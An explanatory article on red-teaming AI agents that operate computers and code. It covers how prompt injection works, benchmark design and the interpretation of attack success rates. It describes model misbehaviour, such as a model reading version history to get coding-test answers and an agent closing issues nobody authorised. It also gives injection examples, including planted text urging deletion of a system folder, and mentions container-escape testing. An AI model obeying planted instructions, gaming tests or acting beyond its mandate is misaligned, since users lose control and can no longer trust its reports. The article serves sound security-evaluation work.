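# Adversarial Testing of AI Agents That Operate Computers

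## What is a computer-use agent, and what can go wrong when it acts?

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result, and choosing again. A *computer-use agent* operates a computer by viewing screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard, and it can often use a command line as well. A *coding agent* reads and edits code and runs commands in a terminal. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. Adversarial testing, or *red teaming*, means deliberately trying to make such a system fail, as an attacker would.

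A chatbot's mistake is bad text, which has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent can mistakenly delete a folder or send an email. Some mistakes can be undone. For example, Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. But no such copy exists for actions on remote systems such as databases, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

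Agents also have more access than they used to. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company's engineers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which they would have refused outright a year earlier. It divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage one failure could do. Better training and safeguards reduce the likelihood, while every new permission increases the potential damage.

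### The agent loop

The model cannot touch a computer. It takes in text and images and puts out text. The rest is the work of the *harness*, the software around the model that gives it tools, carries out its actions and returns the results. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The user types a request. The harness sends it to the model, together with a description of the available tools and any standing instructions from the developer.
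2. The model replies. If the reply is plain text, the loop ends and the user reads the answer. Otherwise the reply contains a *tool call*, a structured request for one action, such as running a command or clicking at a certain point on the screen.
3. The harness carries out the call.
4. The harness adds the result (the command's output, a file's contents, a fresh screenshot) to the model's *context*, the running record that the model takes in before each reply. Then it calls the model again, and the loop returns to step 2.

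Anthropic's developer guide *Computer use tool* uses the term "agent loop" only for the part that repeats without user input. This loop makes agents useful, but it is also where most of the trouble starts. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to fix some failing tests. Claude might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The model chooses all six steps after a request of a few words, and it bases most of them on material the user may never have looked at.

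The model can only output a request for an action, so the harness can stop the action at step 3. It can show the user an approval prompt or, in Claude Code's auto mode, leave the decision to a classifier, which automatically sorts actions into safe and risky. The harness can also run everything in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach.

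A model operating a screen often returns several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, and the harness runs them in order. Anthropic therefore tells developers to place any human approval check before each action. Checking only once per reply could be too late, because a single batch can complete a multistep operation.

### Screens and terminals

The two main forms of agent run the same loop with different inputs and outputs. In the screen-based form, the model receives a picture of the screen and responds with mouse and keyboard actions. OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, lists nine such actions, including clicking, dragging and waiting. The harness carries them out and, in the guide's words, "acts as the hands on the keyboard and mouse". Such an agent can use almost any program that a person can, including programs it could not control any other way.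 It also receives whatever else is on the screen, including advertisements.

A coding agent works mostly in text. It reads file contents and command output, and responds with edits and commands. Claude Code can run any command its user could run from the same terminal, so a single command may do as much good or harm as dozens of clicks by a screen agent.

These forms increasingly overlap. According to Anthropic's computer-use guide, Claude typically has a command line and a text editor alongside the screen tools. OpenAI describes a set-up in which the model writes short scripts to control a browser and looks at screenshots only when it needs to. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* introduces a feature that lets Claude Code, a command-line tool, open apps, click, type and see the screen on a Mac.

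Both forms are recent products. Anthropic released computer use for Claude in October 2024, according to Rahman's programming tutorial *Claude Computer Use*. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that OpenAI released Codex in April 2025. By June 2026 Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). At the end of September, Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's newer agent for multistep office tasks, together had over 35 million weekly users, and ChatGPT as a whole had 1.2 billion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

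Agents are still a small but fast-growing fraction of AI use. The combined count does not show how many of those people let an agent control their screen. The growing share of users who aren't developers also matters for safety, because someone who has never used a terminal can't easily judge whether a command is dangerous.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model may treat data as a command, whereas a database will not run customer data as a command if a programmer passes the two separately. Claude Code's context holds the conversation, file contents, command output and the developer's instructions in one sequence. In Anthropic's computer-use interface, the harness returns each result in a message of the "user" type, which also carries the person's own words.

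The harness labels the result as a result, and developers train models to pay attention to such labels. But the label is also just input, so whether the model treats a sentence as an order or as something to read depends on what it learned in training. No hard barrier enforces this distinction. Anthropic's guide says that Claude will sometimes follow commands it finds on a web page or in an image, even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

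*Prompt injection* is any way of getting a model to follow an attacker's instructions. It is *direct* if the instructions arrive through the user's prompt and *indirect* if they are in content that the agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits this distinction to Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023).

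In their own tests, the researchers placed hostile text where an outsider could plausibly write. For coding agents, they put it in code comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes. For agents that use a screen, they put it in sidebars and advertisements. For agents that work through specialised tools, such as a shop's ordering system, they put it in fields like a customer's message or review.

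A model that ignored every instruction that didn't come from the user wouldn't be useful. A project's files legitimately contain instructions, such as how to build the program or which conventions to follow, and Claude Code looks for a file called CLAUDE.md so that it can follow the instructions in it. But under OpenAI's guide, web pages, emails, documents and tool outputs are all untrusted, and only the user's direct instructions can authorise a risky action.

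That rule is sensible, but the model has to apply it and can misapply it. Some cases are also hard to classify. In February 2026, in an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked the employee to run it. The prompt read like routine set-up work, but its steps included a request to send private credentials to an outside address. The employee launched Claude Code with it. Anthropic counts this as a direct injection because the attacker's words arrived through the user, and points out that defences built around the user's intentions had nothing unusual to detect. OpenAI's guide would class the pasted text as third-party content. But unless the harness marks pasted text, the model receives the same characters whether the user typed or pasted them, and has to guess which from the wording.

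A user may not notice that an agent has been hijacked. Dziemian and colleagues argue that people tend to read only an agent's final message. A hijacked agent can still end with an ordinary report. A record of every action usually exists, but it is long and tedious to read.

### Three categories of risk

Injection is only one way for an agent to do harm. Anthropic sorts the security risks by where the trouble starts.

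*External attackers* act through the tools, files and networks the agent interacts with. Their methods include indirect injection and conventional attacks on the software around the model.

*User misuse* means a user directs the agent to do something harmful, with or without malice. Anthropic includes users who run a destructive command without understanding it or ask the agent to get around an annoying check.

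*Model misbehaviour* is a harmful action that nobody asked for. For instance, Anthropic has seen a Claude model search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. The company does not expect this category to disappear as models improve. Stronger models make fewer of the misreadings and obvious errors seen in weaker ones, but they are better at reaching a goal by means that nobody thought to forbid.

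The categories can overlap. The emailed prompt combined an attacker's intent with a careless user, and a safeguard designed to catch only one of the two may miss the combination. Anthropic therefore sorts its defences by where they act. Some constrain the agent's environment. Others shape the model's behaviour through training or monitor it with classifiers. The rest limit the external content that reaches the agent and what its tools may do. Constraints on the environment have the advantage of working regardless of the cause. If a password never enters the sandbox, no attacker, user or misbehaving model can extract it from there.

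### One request, followed through the loop

Suppose that the maintainer of a small open-source weather app asks a coding agent to summarise the project's open issues, the public list where anybody can report a bug or suggest a feature. There are twelve. Eleven are ordinary. The twelfth suggests a dark colour scheme, and its writer has added a line addressed to AI assistants, asking them to label this suggestion as top priority. (The example is invented, and about as harmless as an injection can be.)

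The first thing that can go wrong is the request itself. This one is innocent, but the maintainer could have asked for abusive replies to every critic, or told the agent to close all old issues without realising how many still mattered. The model's training to refuse harmful requests may prevent the abusive replies. Closing old issues looks like normal housekeeping, so the model probably won't refuse, and a confirmation prompt before a mass closure has a better chance of preventing the mistake.

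Next the model requests the list of issues, and the harness fetches it. Suppose the model finds two reports of the same bug and requests to close one of them. Closing it might be helpful, but the maintainer wanted a summary and nobody authorised the closure, so this is a small case of misbehaviour. An approval prompt or auto mode's classifier could stop the call before it runs. If the maintainer gave the agent read-only access, the call fails even if it is approved.

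The planted line arrives with the results, which a classifier can scan for suspicious instructions. When the classifier in Anthropic's computer-use tool flags one, the model is prompted to check whether the instruction really came from the user. Training may also lead the model to treat the line as part of the text it has to summarise. If both defences fail, the model's next tool call will try to change the label, and the approval step or the read-only access may still block it.

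Fewer safeguards apply when the agent then writes its summary. Even an agent that cannot change anything on the project's site can put the dark colour scheme at the top of its list and call it urgent. That takes no further tool call, so there is no action for the harness to refuse or the sandbox to block. The maintainer might catch it by reading the twelve issues, but the agent was supposed to do that reading for them.

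### What red teaming adds

An ordinary test of this agent would give it a few hundred issue lists and grade the summaries. This would show whether it can summarise, but very little about how it handles the planted line, because ordinary lists contain almost no text written to mislead an agent. A fault that shows up on one input in ten thousand hardly affects an average score or normal use, but it matters once somebody can produce that input at will. Red teamers therefore search for such inputs. When they test for misuse, they make the harmful requests themselves, and when they test for misbehaviour, they can put a tempting shortcut in the agent's way.

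An agent can do the user's task well and also do the attacker's, so a good summary from the agent doesn't show that nothing went wrong. In most of their scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues therefore check separately whether the agent took the harmful action and whether its final message revealed the attack.

A fixed set of attacks also soon stops being informative. Attackers change their methods once they see what a defence blocks, and Dziemian and colleagues note that later, adaptive attacks have got past defences that had been reported to stop every attack. Their answer is to repeat the exercise regularly, with people trying new attacks on the latest models.

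Ordinary tests can reward the wrong behavior. For example, a coding test that grades only the final answer gives full marks to a model that copies the answer from the version history.

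## How is an adversarial test of an agent built and run?

To find out whether an agent would delete somebody's files, a tester has to give it files and the ability to delete them. Without that ability, the test only measures what the agent writes about deleting files. The files can be fake, and the computer can be one that nobody needs.

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set-up of this kind for computer-use agents. It was still in use in October 2026, when *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) tested a new defence with cases drawn from it. In one case, a user asks the agent to install a Python package with the help of a forum post. An outsider has added text to the page that presents deleting a system folder as part of the installation. The agent reads the page, opens a terminal and begins the installation. Afterwards, a script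 checks whether the folder still exists.

### The parts of a test

The agent works on a Linux desktop inside a *virtual machine*, a computer simulated in software, so anything it breaks is separate from the physical computer. Liao and colleagues took the desktop from OSWorld, an existing *benchmark* (a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring them). OSWorld's browser can open the live web, where a hijacked agent could post a file for anyone to read, so the researchers ran their own copies of three web platforms for the agent to visit: a forum modelled on Reddit, the chat service RocketChat and the file-sharing service OwnCloud. The isolation is probably incomplete, because several tasks involve downloading software from public servers.

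Each platform has three ordinary tasks, such as installing a program, changing a setting or downloading a project. Each task requires the agent to read something online and then act on the local machine. The user's request comes in a vague version and a detailed one that gives the agent more technical guidance. Before planting any attacks, the researchers checked that the agents could do the tasks, because you learn very little from a failed attack on an installation if the agent can't install the package anyway.

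Liao and colleagues place hostile text only where an ordinary user could write, in a forum comment, a chat message or a shared file. They consider it unrealistic to let the attacker control a whole page or put up pop-ups, as some earlier studies did. Their attacker cannot see the user's request and has to guess it from the topic of the page, but in the test the planted text always fits the task. The results therefore show how an agent responds to a well-aimed attack, but not how often it would encounter one.

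Some of the 24 attacker goals involve sending a private file to the attacker, others involve deleting, altering or locking files, and the rest involve overloading the machine or stopping one of its services. Many goals specify an exact file so that a script can check whether the attack succeeded. A real attacker would have to guess the file's name, but the researchers argue that people do have files with obvious names and that some system files exist on every machine of the same type.

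The attacks are written in either plain language or code. The benchmark has 864 cases, which combine three platforms, three tasks per platform, two phrasings, the two forms of attack and 24 goals. These cases cover only 216 different pairings of a task with a goal, each repeated four times in slightly different words, so the benchmark is less varied than its size suggests.

Testers can restore the virtual machine to a saved snapshot after each run, so that a folder deleted in one run isn't missing in the next. Sharing one environment between different tests can also distort results. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark in which every task used the same few emails, files and database records. Some tasks required files that didn't exist, and when the agent failed them, the benchmark counted the failures as legitimate work blocked by the defence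 under test.

### Starting at the planted content

In early trials, GPT-4o often got lost on the way to the page that carried the attack. The folder stays intact in such a run, but the run doesn't show whether the agent would have resisted the attack. So in most of their tests, Liao and colleagues use prepared actions to open the right page before the agent takes over. The agent then has 10 steps, instead of the 50 it has when it starts from the beginning, which makes it practical to run hundreds of cases.

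They ran 50 high-risk cases both ways. The attack success rate here is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal was reached. When the agent had to find the page itself, the rate fell from 100% to 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 94% to 42% for Operator, OpenAI's early computer-use agent, whose requests for confirmation were automatically approved.

Part of that drop may come from how the researchers chose the cases. They picked the 50 with the highest success rates in the shortened test, and cases picked for extreme scores tend to score less extremely the next time, regardless of other changes. But the researchers also reviewed the full runs by hand and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored the attack in only 3 of the 25 runs where it withstood one. In 15 it never reached the planted text, and in 7 it tried to follow the text and failed. The shortened test was right about this model's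 willingness to follow the planted text but badly overstated how often the attacks would succeed.

With this shortcut, some agents wasted steps leaving the page and coming back to make sure it was the right one, so the researchers reworded the tasks to make clear that it was. That wording may make text on the page look more trustworthy than it would to an agent that had found the page by searching. The 10-step limit also makes attacked agents look less useful than they are, because an agent that uses its steps on the attacker's task may have none left for the user's.

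Newer agents are capable enough that they rarely fail to reach the planted text, so the shortcut mainly saves money when testing them. In the full runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached the text every time, and Claude Opus 4.5 missed it twice in 46 runs.

### Judging whether an attack succeeded

RedTeamCUA's scripts inspect the machine after the run. They return the same result whether the agent deleted a folder by clicking or by typing a command, and planted text can't change the result of a script that only checks whether the folder exists.

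Such a script doesn't register failed attempts. In the shortened tests, no agent got a private file to the attacker through the forum or OwnCloud, so the scripts recorded a success rate of zero. Yet GPT-4o tried to in 88% of those cases on the forum and 73% on OwnCloud. Liao and colleagues therefore also report an *attempt rate*, the share of cases in which the agent tries to carry out the attacker's goal. Measuring it required a second model to read what the agent had written and done.

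A check of the final state also misses harm that changes nothing on the machine, such as a slanted summary of the weather app's issues.

When the tools are simulated, the recorded state can be wrong. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared the descriptions of simulated tools with their behavior. AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work with mock email, banking and travel services, has 25 tools that change the recorded state, and at least five of them did not match their descriptions. One car-rental tool repeats the requested end time in its confirmation message but never stores it. A fault like this distorts a score only if the scoring depends on the missing information. In another benchmark, tau2-bench, none of the reference solutions ran into the faults that the audit found.

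MedAgentBench tests agents on simulated medical records. Its software returns a success message whenever the agent submits a change to a record, although no record ever changes, and the grader relies on that message. The benchmark's makers documented this shortcut in their paper, but the agent has no way to detect it. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports that the grader also accepted all 38 runs in which the researchers had made the agent skip a precautionary laboratory check.

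Another method is to search the log for the tool call the attacker wanted. This is easy, but it can badly overcount successful attacks if the search is too loose. The benchmark that Shaw audited counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the attacker's target tool, for any purpose. But the user's own task often required the same tool, so an agent that ignored the attack and queried the database as asked would count as hijacked. Shaw rescored 258 recorded attack runs. Matching by tool name alone gave 56 successful attacks (21.7%). Also checking the *arguments*, the details of what the agent asked the tool to do, reduced that to 3 (1.2%).

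The same benchmark had failed to plant 39 of its 43 attacks. Its software placed the hostile text only if a description field matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it ran the test without the text, gave no warning, and still counted the run as an attack. One small open model had an attack success rate of 62.8% under the old set-up. In Shaw's corrected version, it reached the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and followed it in none. This is one researcher's audit of one benchmark, so it can't show how common such faults are. The original benchmark saved only percentages, not records of individual runs, so nobody could have found the errors from its published results. Shaw's replacement saves every tool call and won't start if the planted text has nowhere to go or if the task would never lead the agent to it.

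Checking an action's arguments is better but still crude. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) counts an attack as successful if a target string appears anywhere in the arguments. If that string were the attacker's address, an agent that emailed its user a warning containing it could count as hijacked. A screen agent's actions often contain no text to match, since a click is just a position. For its 50 pop-up tasks, *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) checks whether the click landed inside the pop-up. If the pop-up has a close button, pressing it would presumably count as falling for the attack.

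Many harms depend on context that no such rule captures. *AgentAuditor* (2025) criticises AgentDojo's scoring as too mechanical for this reason. The usual alternative is a *model judge*, a language model that reads the transcript of the run and decides whether the agent did something unsafe. A judge can work where the right answer depends on what the user meant, but text planted to mislead the agent can also mislead the judge, which is why Liao and colleagues object to using judges in tests of prompt injection. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, lists graders that paste the agent's own output into the judge's instructions, where it can also influence the judge.

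A judge can also go wrong without any attacker. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), judges tend to treat an agent's confident closing message as evidence that it finished the job, even when the state of the environment shows otherwise. Accuracy also depends heavily on what the judge sees. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* gave six open-weight models 416 clinical runs with deliberately inserted errors, along with the correct versions. Judges who saw only the final answer couldn't detect errors that left it unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. Seeing the clinical evidence improved their verdicts considerably. Seeing the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it made them worse at noticing misreported values.

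The best results in that study came from combining the judges with a rule-based checker that could read the full patient record, which together caught 97% of the inserted errors. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a similar division. Fixed checks handle whatever the tool arguments or the final state can settle, and a judge handles cases that depend on the meaning of a request. The judge doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning or which experimental group the run belongs to. Only actions the agent carried out count as violations, so an action stopped by a safeguard counts as safe. This is reasonable in a test of the whole system but misleading in a test of the model's intentions.

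### Simulated tools, copied websites and the live internet

Simulated tools are the environment that takes the least work to set up and run. Shaw's test needs five of them and a small in-memory database. The agent can't do any real damage, and the environment is easy to reset. But the agent gets short, clean results from tools that nearly always work, and never has to deal with a cluttered page or a button in an unexpected place.

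RedTeamCUA's platforms are working web applications with their own databases and mostly realistic content, but they are less busy than the originals. Each platform has one place for planted text, and the researchers didn't add the stream of unrelated messages that a real office chat would have. Each test machine needs 100 to 200 gigabytes of storage, and Liao and colleagues give cost as the reason for the 10-step limit.

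*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) describes a much larger platform with more than 50 environments, including imitations of Gmail, PayPal and Slack. The environments reproduce both the screens people use and the tool interfaces agents use. Each can return to any saved state, and scripts check outcomes such as whether a forbidden payment went through. The project took 17 specialists about 16,000 hours over 20 months, plus roughly $120,000 in AI model fees. The team argues that results will carry over to the real services because the interfaces match. This is plausible, but tests inside the imitations can't confirm it.

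Some researchers have tested agents on the live internet, where they don't need to imitate real sites but have less control. Pages change between runs, so a second tester may not be able to repeat the first one's result. Testers cannot restore a stranger's inbox from a snapshot, and a successful attack may harm people who never agreed to take part. Copies seem better for attacks that send data away or destroy it, even though they have less activity than real sites. Live testing makes more sense for harmless goals, such as getting an agent to visit a page that the testers own.

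Some tests meant to run in a closed environment have accidentally reached the live internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, offers free tools for building these closed environments, called sandboxes. Its testing framework, Inspect, runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, treats which tools the agent may use, how firmly to shield the host computer, and what the agent may reach over the network as separate decisions. An agent that only edits text files may need little more than a *container*, a lightweight form of isolation in which programs share the host's operating system. The toolkit also provides full virtual machines for high-risk tests. When AISI tests whether agents can break out of containers, it puts each container inside a hardened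 virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still confined to the virtual machine.

### The harness is part of the test

Every test of an agent tests the model and its harness together, so the result is not a score for the model alone. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested the same model in two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, on identical copies of a project. On one variant of an attack, only Claude Code caught the problem, because it has a checkpoint before actions run. On another, Copilot CLI did better because its standing instructions emphasize security more.

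On a larger scale, Chen and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded more often in the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, than in OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can operate a computer. Indirect attacks succeeded in 46.7% of tasks in the SDK and 35.6% in OpenClaw. When the user was the attacker, the figures were 58.8% and 38.6%. The model was about equally good at ordinary tasks in both. One possible cause is that the SDK tends to run several tool calls at once, whereas OpenClaw runs them one at a time. In the SDK, the researchers often saw agents carry out a harmful action first and refuse it afterwards.

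The comparison isn't entirely fair to the OpenAI toolkit. An automated attacker had refined the attacks against an agent that used that toolkit and a related model, GPT-5.1, and the researchers then replayed them unchanged on every other setup. Attacks tuned on one harness may work better on that harness. The gap also varied by field, and OpenClaw did slightly worse in browser tasks. So the experiment shows that the harness matters, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

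Testers also change how agents act and what they see. RedTeamCUA's desktop couldn't process the action formats of Operator and Claude's computer-use version, so Liao and colleagues had GPT-4o translate each action into code. These agents typically made one click or keystroke per step, while general-purpose models in OSWorld's standard harness could make several, so the ten-step limit was tighter for Operator and Claude's computer-use version. Adding a text description of the screen's contents to the screenshots lowered the attack success rate for almost every agent, including from 31% to 16% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's computer-use version.

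The set-up also includes assumptions about how a user would behave. Operator asks for confirmation before critical actions, but no person was there to answer during the test. The researchers counted an attack as blocked if a confirmation request or a warning from Operator's injection detector interrupted it. On that assumption, 7.6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 30.9% when the test software approved everything, as an inattentive user might.

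A test is more realistic when it runs the product that people actually use. Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE*, an add-on for AISI's framework, runs Claude Code and Codex inside a sandbox and passes their requests to the model the tester has chosen. AISI's *Agent Bridge*, the guide to the underlying mechanism, describes several ways the test still differs from normal use by default. Claude Code normally gives some background work to a smaller model, but in the test the main model does that work too. The product's own settings for things like reasoning effort don't apply. Web search is unavailable because it runs on the model provider's computers and would bypass the sandbox's network rules.

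Testers can switch most of this back on if they know about it. A missing search tool is easy to overlook because the transcript looks the same as when the model chooses not to search. Inspect therefore logs a warning whenever it withholds a tool.

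## What does a published attack success rate tell you?

In September 2026 Anthropic published attack success rates from 0.07% to 56.87% for one model, Claude Fable 5.1, in its *system card*, the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model. Both figures are the share of attempts in which planted text got the agent to do what the attacker wanted. The lower rate is for an agent operating a screen, and the higher is for a coding agent facing a stronger attacker. A single rate for "Fable 5.1" therefore means little unless the reader also knows the kind of agent, the attacker, the number of tries and what counts as a try.

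### What the fraction counts

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of chances the attacker had. For an attack to succeed, the agent has to come across the planted text, try to do what it asks, and manage to do it. A low rate can come from failure at any of these steps, but only the second shows whether the text fooled the model.

Suppose one agent finds the page with the planted text in 40% of runs, tries to obey the text in 80% of those, and is competent enough to succeed in half of its attempts. Its attack success rate is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 16%. A second agent always finds the page, tries to obey 20% of the time, and succeeds in 95% of its attempts, for a rate of 19%. The first agent looks slightly safer, although it is four times as likely to try to obey the planted text once it reads it. Its attack success rate will also rise as it gets better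 at using a computer.

The attempt rate doesn't depend on whether the agent was competent enough to finish. It would be 32% for the first agent and 20% for the second. But an agent that gets lost before it reaches the planted text still counts as having resisted. Anthropic deals with that problem in its browser test for Claude Opus 4.8 by counting only the injections that the model viewed. Its injection tables don't include attempt rates, though, so an agent that tried to obey and failed presumably also counts as having resisted.

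An agent can also score 0% by refusing to do anything, or by stopping work whenever it finds an instruction in a document. Testers therefore need to measure the share of attacked runs in which the agent still does what the user asked.

With safeguards on, attacks on Opus 4.8 in coding succeeded in 2.09% of attempts, compared with 0.43% for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic called this nearly fivefold increase a slight regression and argued that the newer model strikes a better balance between robustness and false alarms. That may be right, but readers can't check it because the injection tables include attack success rates but not false alarm rates.

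An attack success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or environments. For the browser test, Anthropic used 129 environments with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, 31.5% of the attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 62.8% of the environments. With safeguards, the figures were 0.5% and 3.9%. The per-attempt rate is the better guide to how often one poisoned page would hijack one visit, while the per-environment rate is the better guide to how many situations offer a persistent attacker some way in.

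Those figures are for the model with *extended thinking* switched on, so it reasons at length before acting. With thinking off, the unprotected rate fell to 17.8% of attempts, but in the coding test the rate rose from 7.03% to 17.44%. Changing this one setting can therefore roughly halve or double the result, depending on the test.

### Repeated attempts

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability

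1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Agent Red Teaming is a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in attacking AI agents. Anthropic reports that attacks from the benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and around 5–6% of the time after 100 "adaptive" attempts. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%.

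The simplest explanation for the gap is rounding. "Roughly 0.1%" could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, which means the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts could be anything from 4.9% to 13.9%. A true rate of 0.06% would give about 6%, which would account for the whole gap.

Some scenarios may also be much easier to attack than others. Suppose that 18 of the benchmark's 19 scenarios are unbreakable and 1.9% of attempts on the other succeed, so the average is still 0.1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, there is an 85% chance that the weak one has been broken at least once, but the average across all 19 is only 4.5%. Such unevenness always makes the result lower than the formula's, because repeated successes against the same scenario count only once.

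The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for that older model on a Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rates would be 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Rounding can't explain the difference. All 100 attempts failed over a third of the time, which suggests that the weaknesses were concentrated in certain scenarios.

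None of this shows that Opus 4.7 gets better at resisting a persistent attacker, or that adapting is useless. An attacker who learned from each failure would be more likely to succeed on later attempts than on the first, which would raise the measured success rate.

These attempts were also probably not adaptive in that sense. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, contestants had developed and refined the attacks against various earlier models, and Gray Swan chose ones that worked on several. The attackers had therefore adapted, but apparently to models other than Opus 4.7. The 5–6% is better read as the result of 100 draws from a set of strong older attacks, and someone working on Opus 4.7 directly might succeed considerably more often.

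An average attack success rate of 0.1% could mean that every attack works once in a thousand tries, or that one attack in a thousand works every time. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes, each with an agent that summarises the mail. In the first case, the attacker can expect to hijack about one agent. In the second, an attacker who has found the text that works will hijack all thousand. Repeating each attack several times and reporting its results separately would distinguish the two cases.

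### When no attack succeeds

A success rate of zero also doesn't rule out a real weakness. If the true rate were 3%, the chance that 100 independent attempts would all fail is 0.97^100, or just under 5%. So after 100 failed attempts, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3%. For other numbers of attempts, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

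Repeats of one scenario are not independent trials in this sense. In the coding tests that Anthropic reported with Opus 4.8, another model, Claude Mythos Preview, withstood all 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios when thinking was on. Treating all 8,000 attempts as independent gives an upper limit of 0.04%, which applies at best to those 40 scenarios. For estimating the share of other coding tasks that might contain a weakness, the sample size is 40, and the upper limit is about 7%. Even that assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of coding tasks, but people designed them for a test.

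Opus 5, a later Claude model, shows how misleading the larger sample size can be. When Anthropic tested it on screen tasks, 0.54% of 2,800 attack attempts succeeded, or about 15. If each success had been equally likely to occur in any of the 14 scenarios, about nine scenarios would have had at least one. Instead, all the successes were in one scenario, and the model had no known weakness in the other 13, which the 0.54% figure doesn't show. Similarly, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when it ran in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, with auto mode on, but that result is compatible with a weakness in about 2% of similar scenarios.

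With so few scenarios, one lucky attempt can also change the result substantially. On the 14 screen tasks, adding safeguards to Opus 4.8 lowered the share of individual attempts that succeeded from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Anthropic explains that the whole increase came from one scenario, in which the attacker succeeded once in 200 attempts with the safeguards and never without them.

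These calculations all assume that the attacker stays the same, so a statistical bound on one attacker's success can't predict how well a stronger one will do. Early in 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted every attack in a coding environment, even across 200 attempts. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, which improves through training, at first found no attack that worked on Anthropic's latest models in coding. Anthropic then had Gray Swan train a stronger version against Opus 4.6 and other older models. That version succeeded in 60% of the coding scenarios against the newer Opus 4.7.

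### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's recent cards cover coding agents, agents that work through specialised tools, agents that operate a screen, and browser agents. The table gives Anthropic's published results for Fable 5.1 with thinking on. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and screen tests and 10 in the browser test.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts, no injection safeguards | Scenarios that fell | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios that fell |
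|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Screen | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The coding and screen tests used *probes* as safeguards, which are detectors that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser test used auto mode, which adds a classifier that can block the agent's actions. So the right-hand columns don't all measure the same protection.

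The table's results for Fable 5.1 also include answers from older models. When Fable's classifiers flag a request as related to cyberattacks or biology, an older model answers instead. For cyber-related requests, that model is Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

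With the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was among them. That implies a success rate of nearly nine in ten against the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A classifier decided which requests Fable 5.1 would see, so this result doesn't show that the model is almost immune on its own. The attacks that reached it were those that didn't look like cyberattacks, and they may have been the weaker ones.

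Testing the two models together makes sense because customers get the combination. Oddly, though, a safeguard against misuse sends some of the most dangerous inputs to the model that is easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

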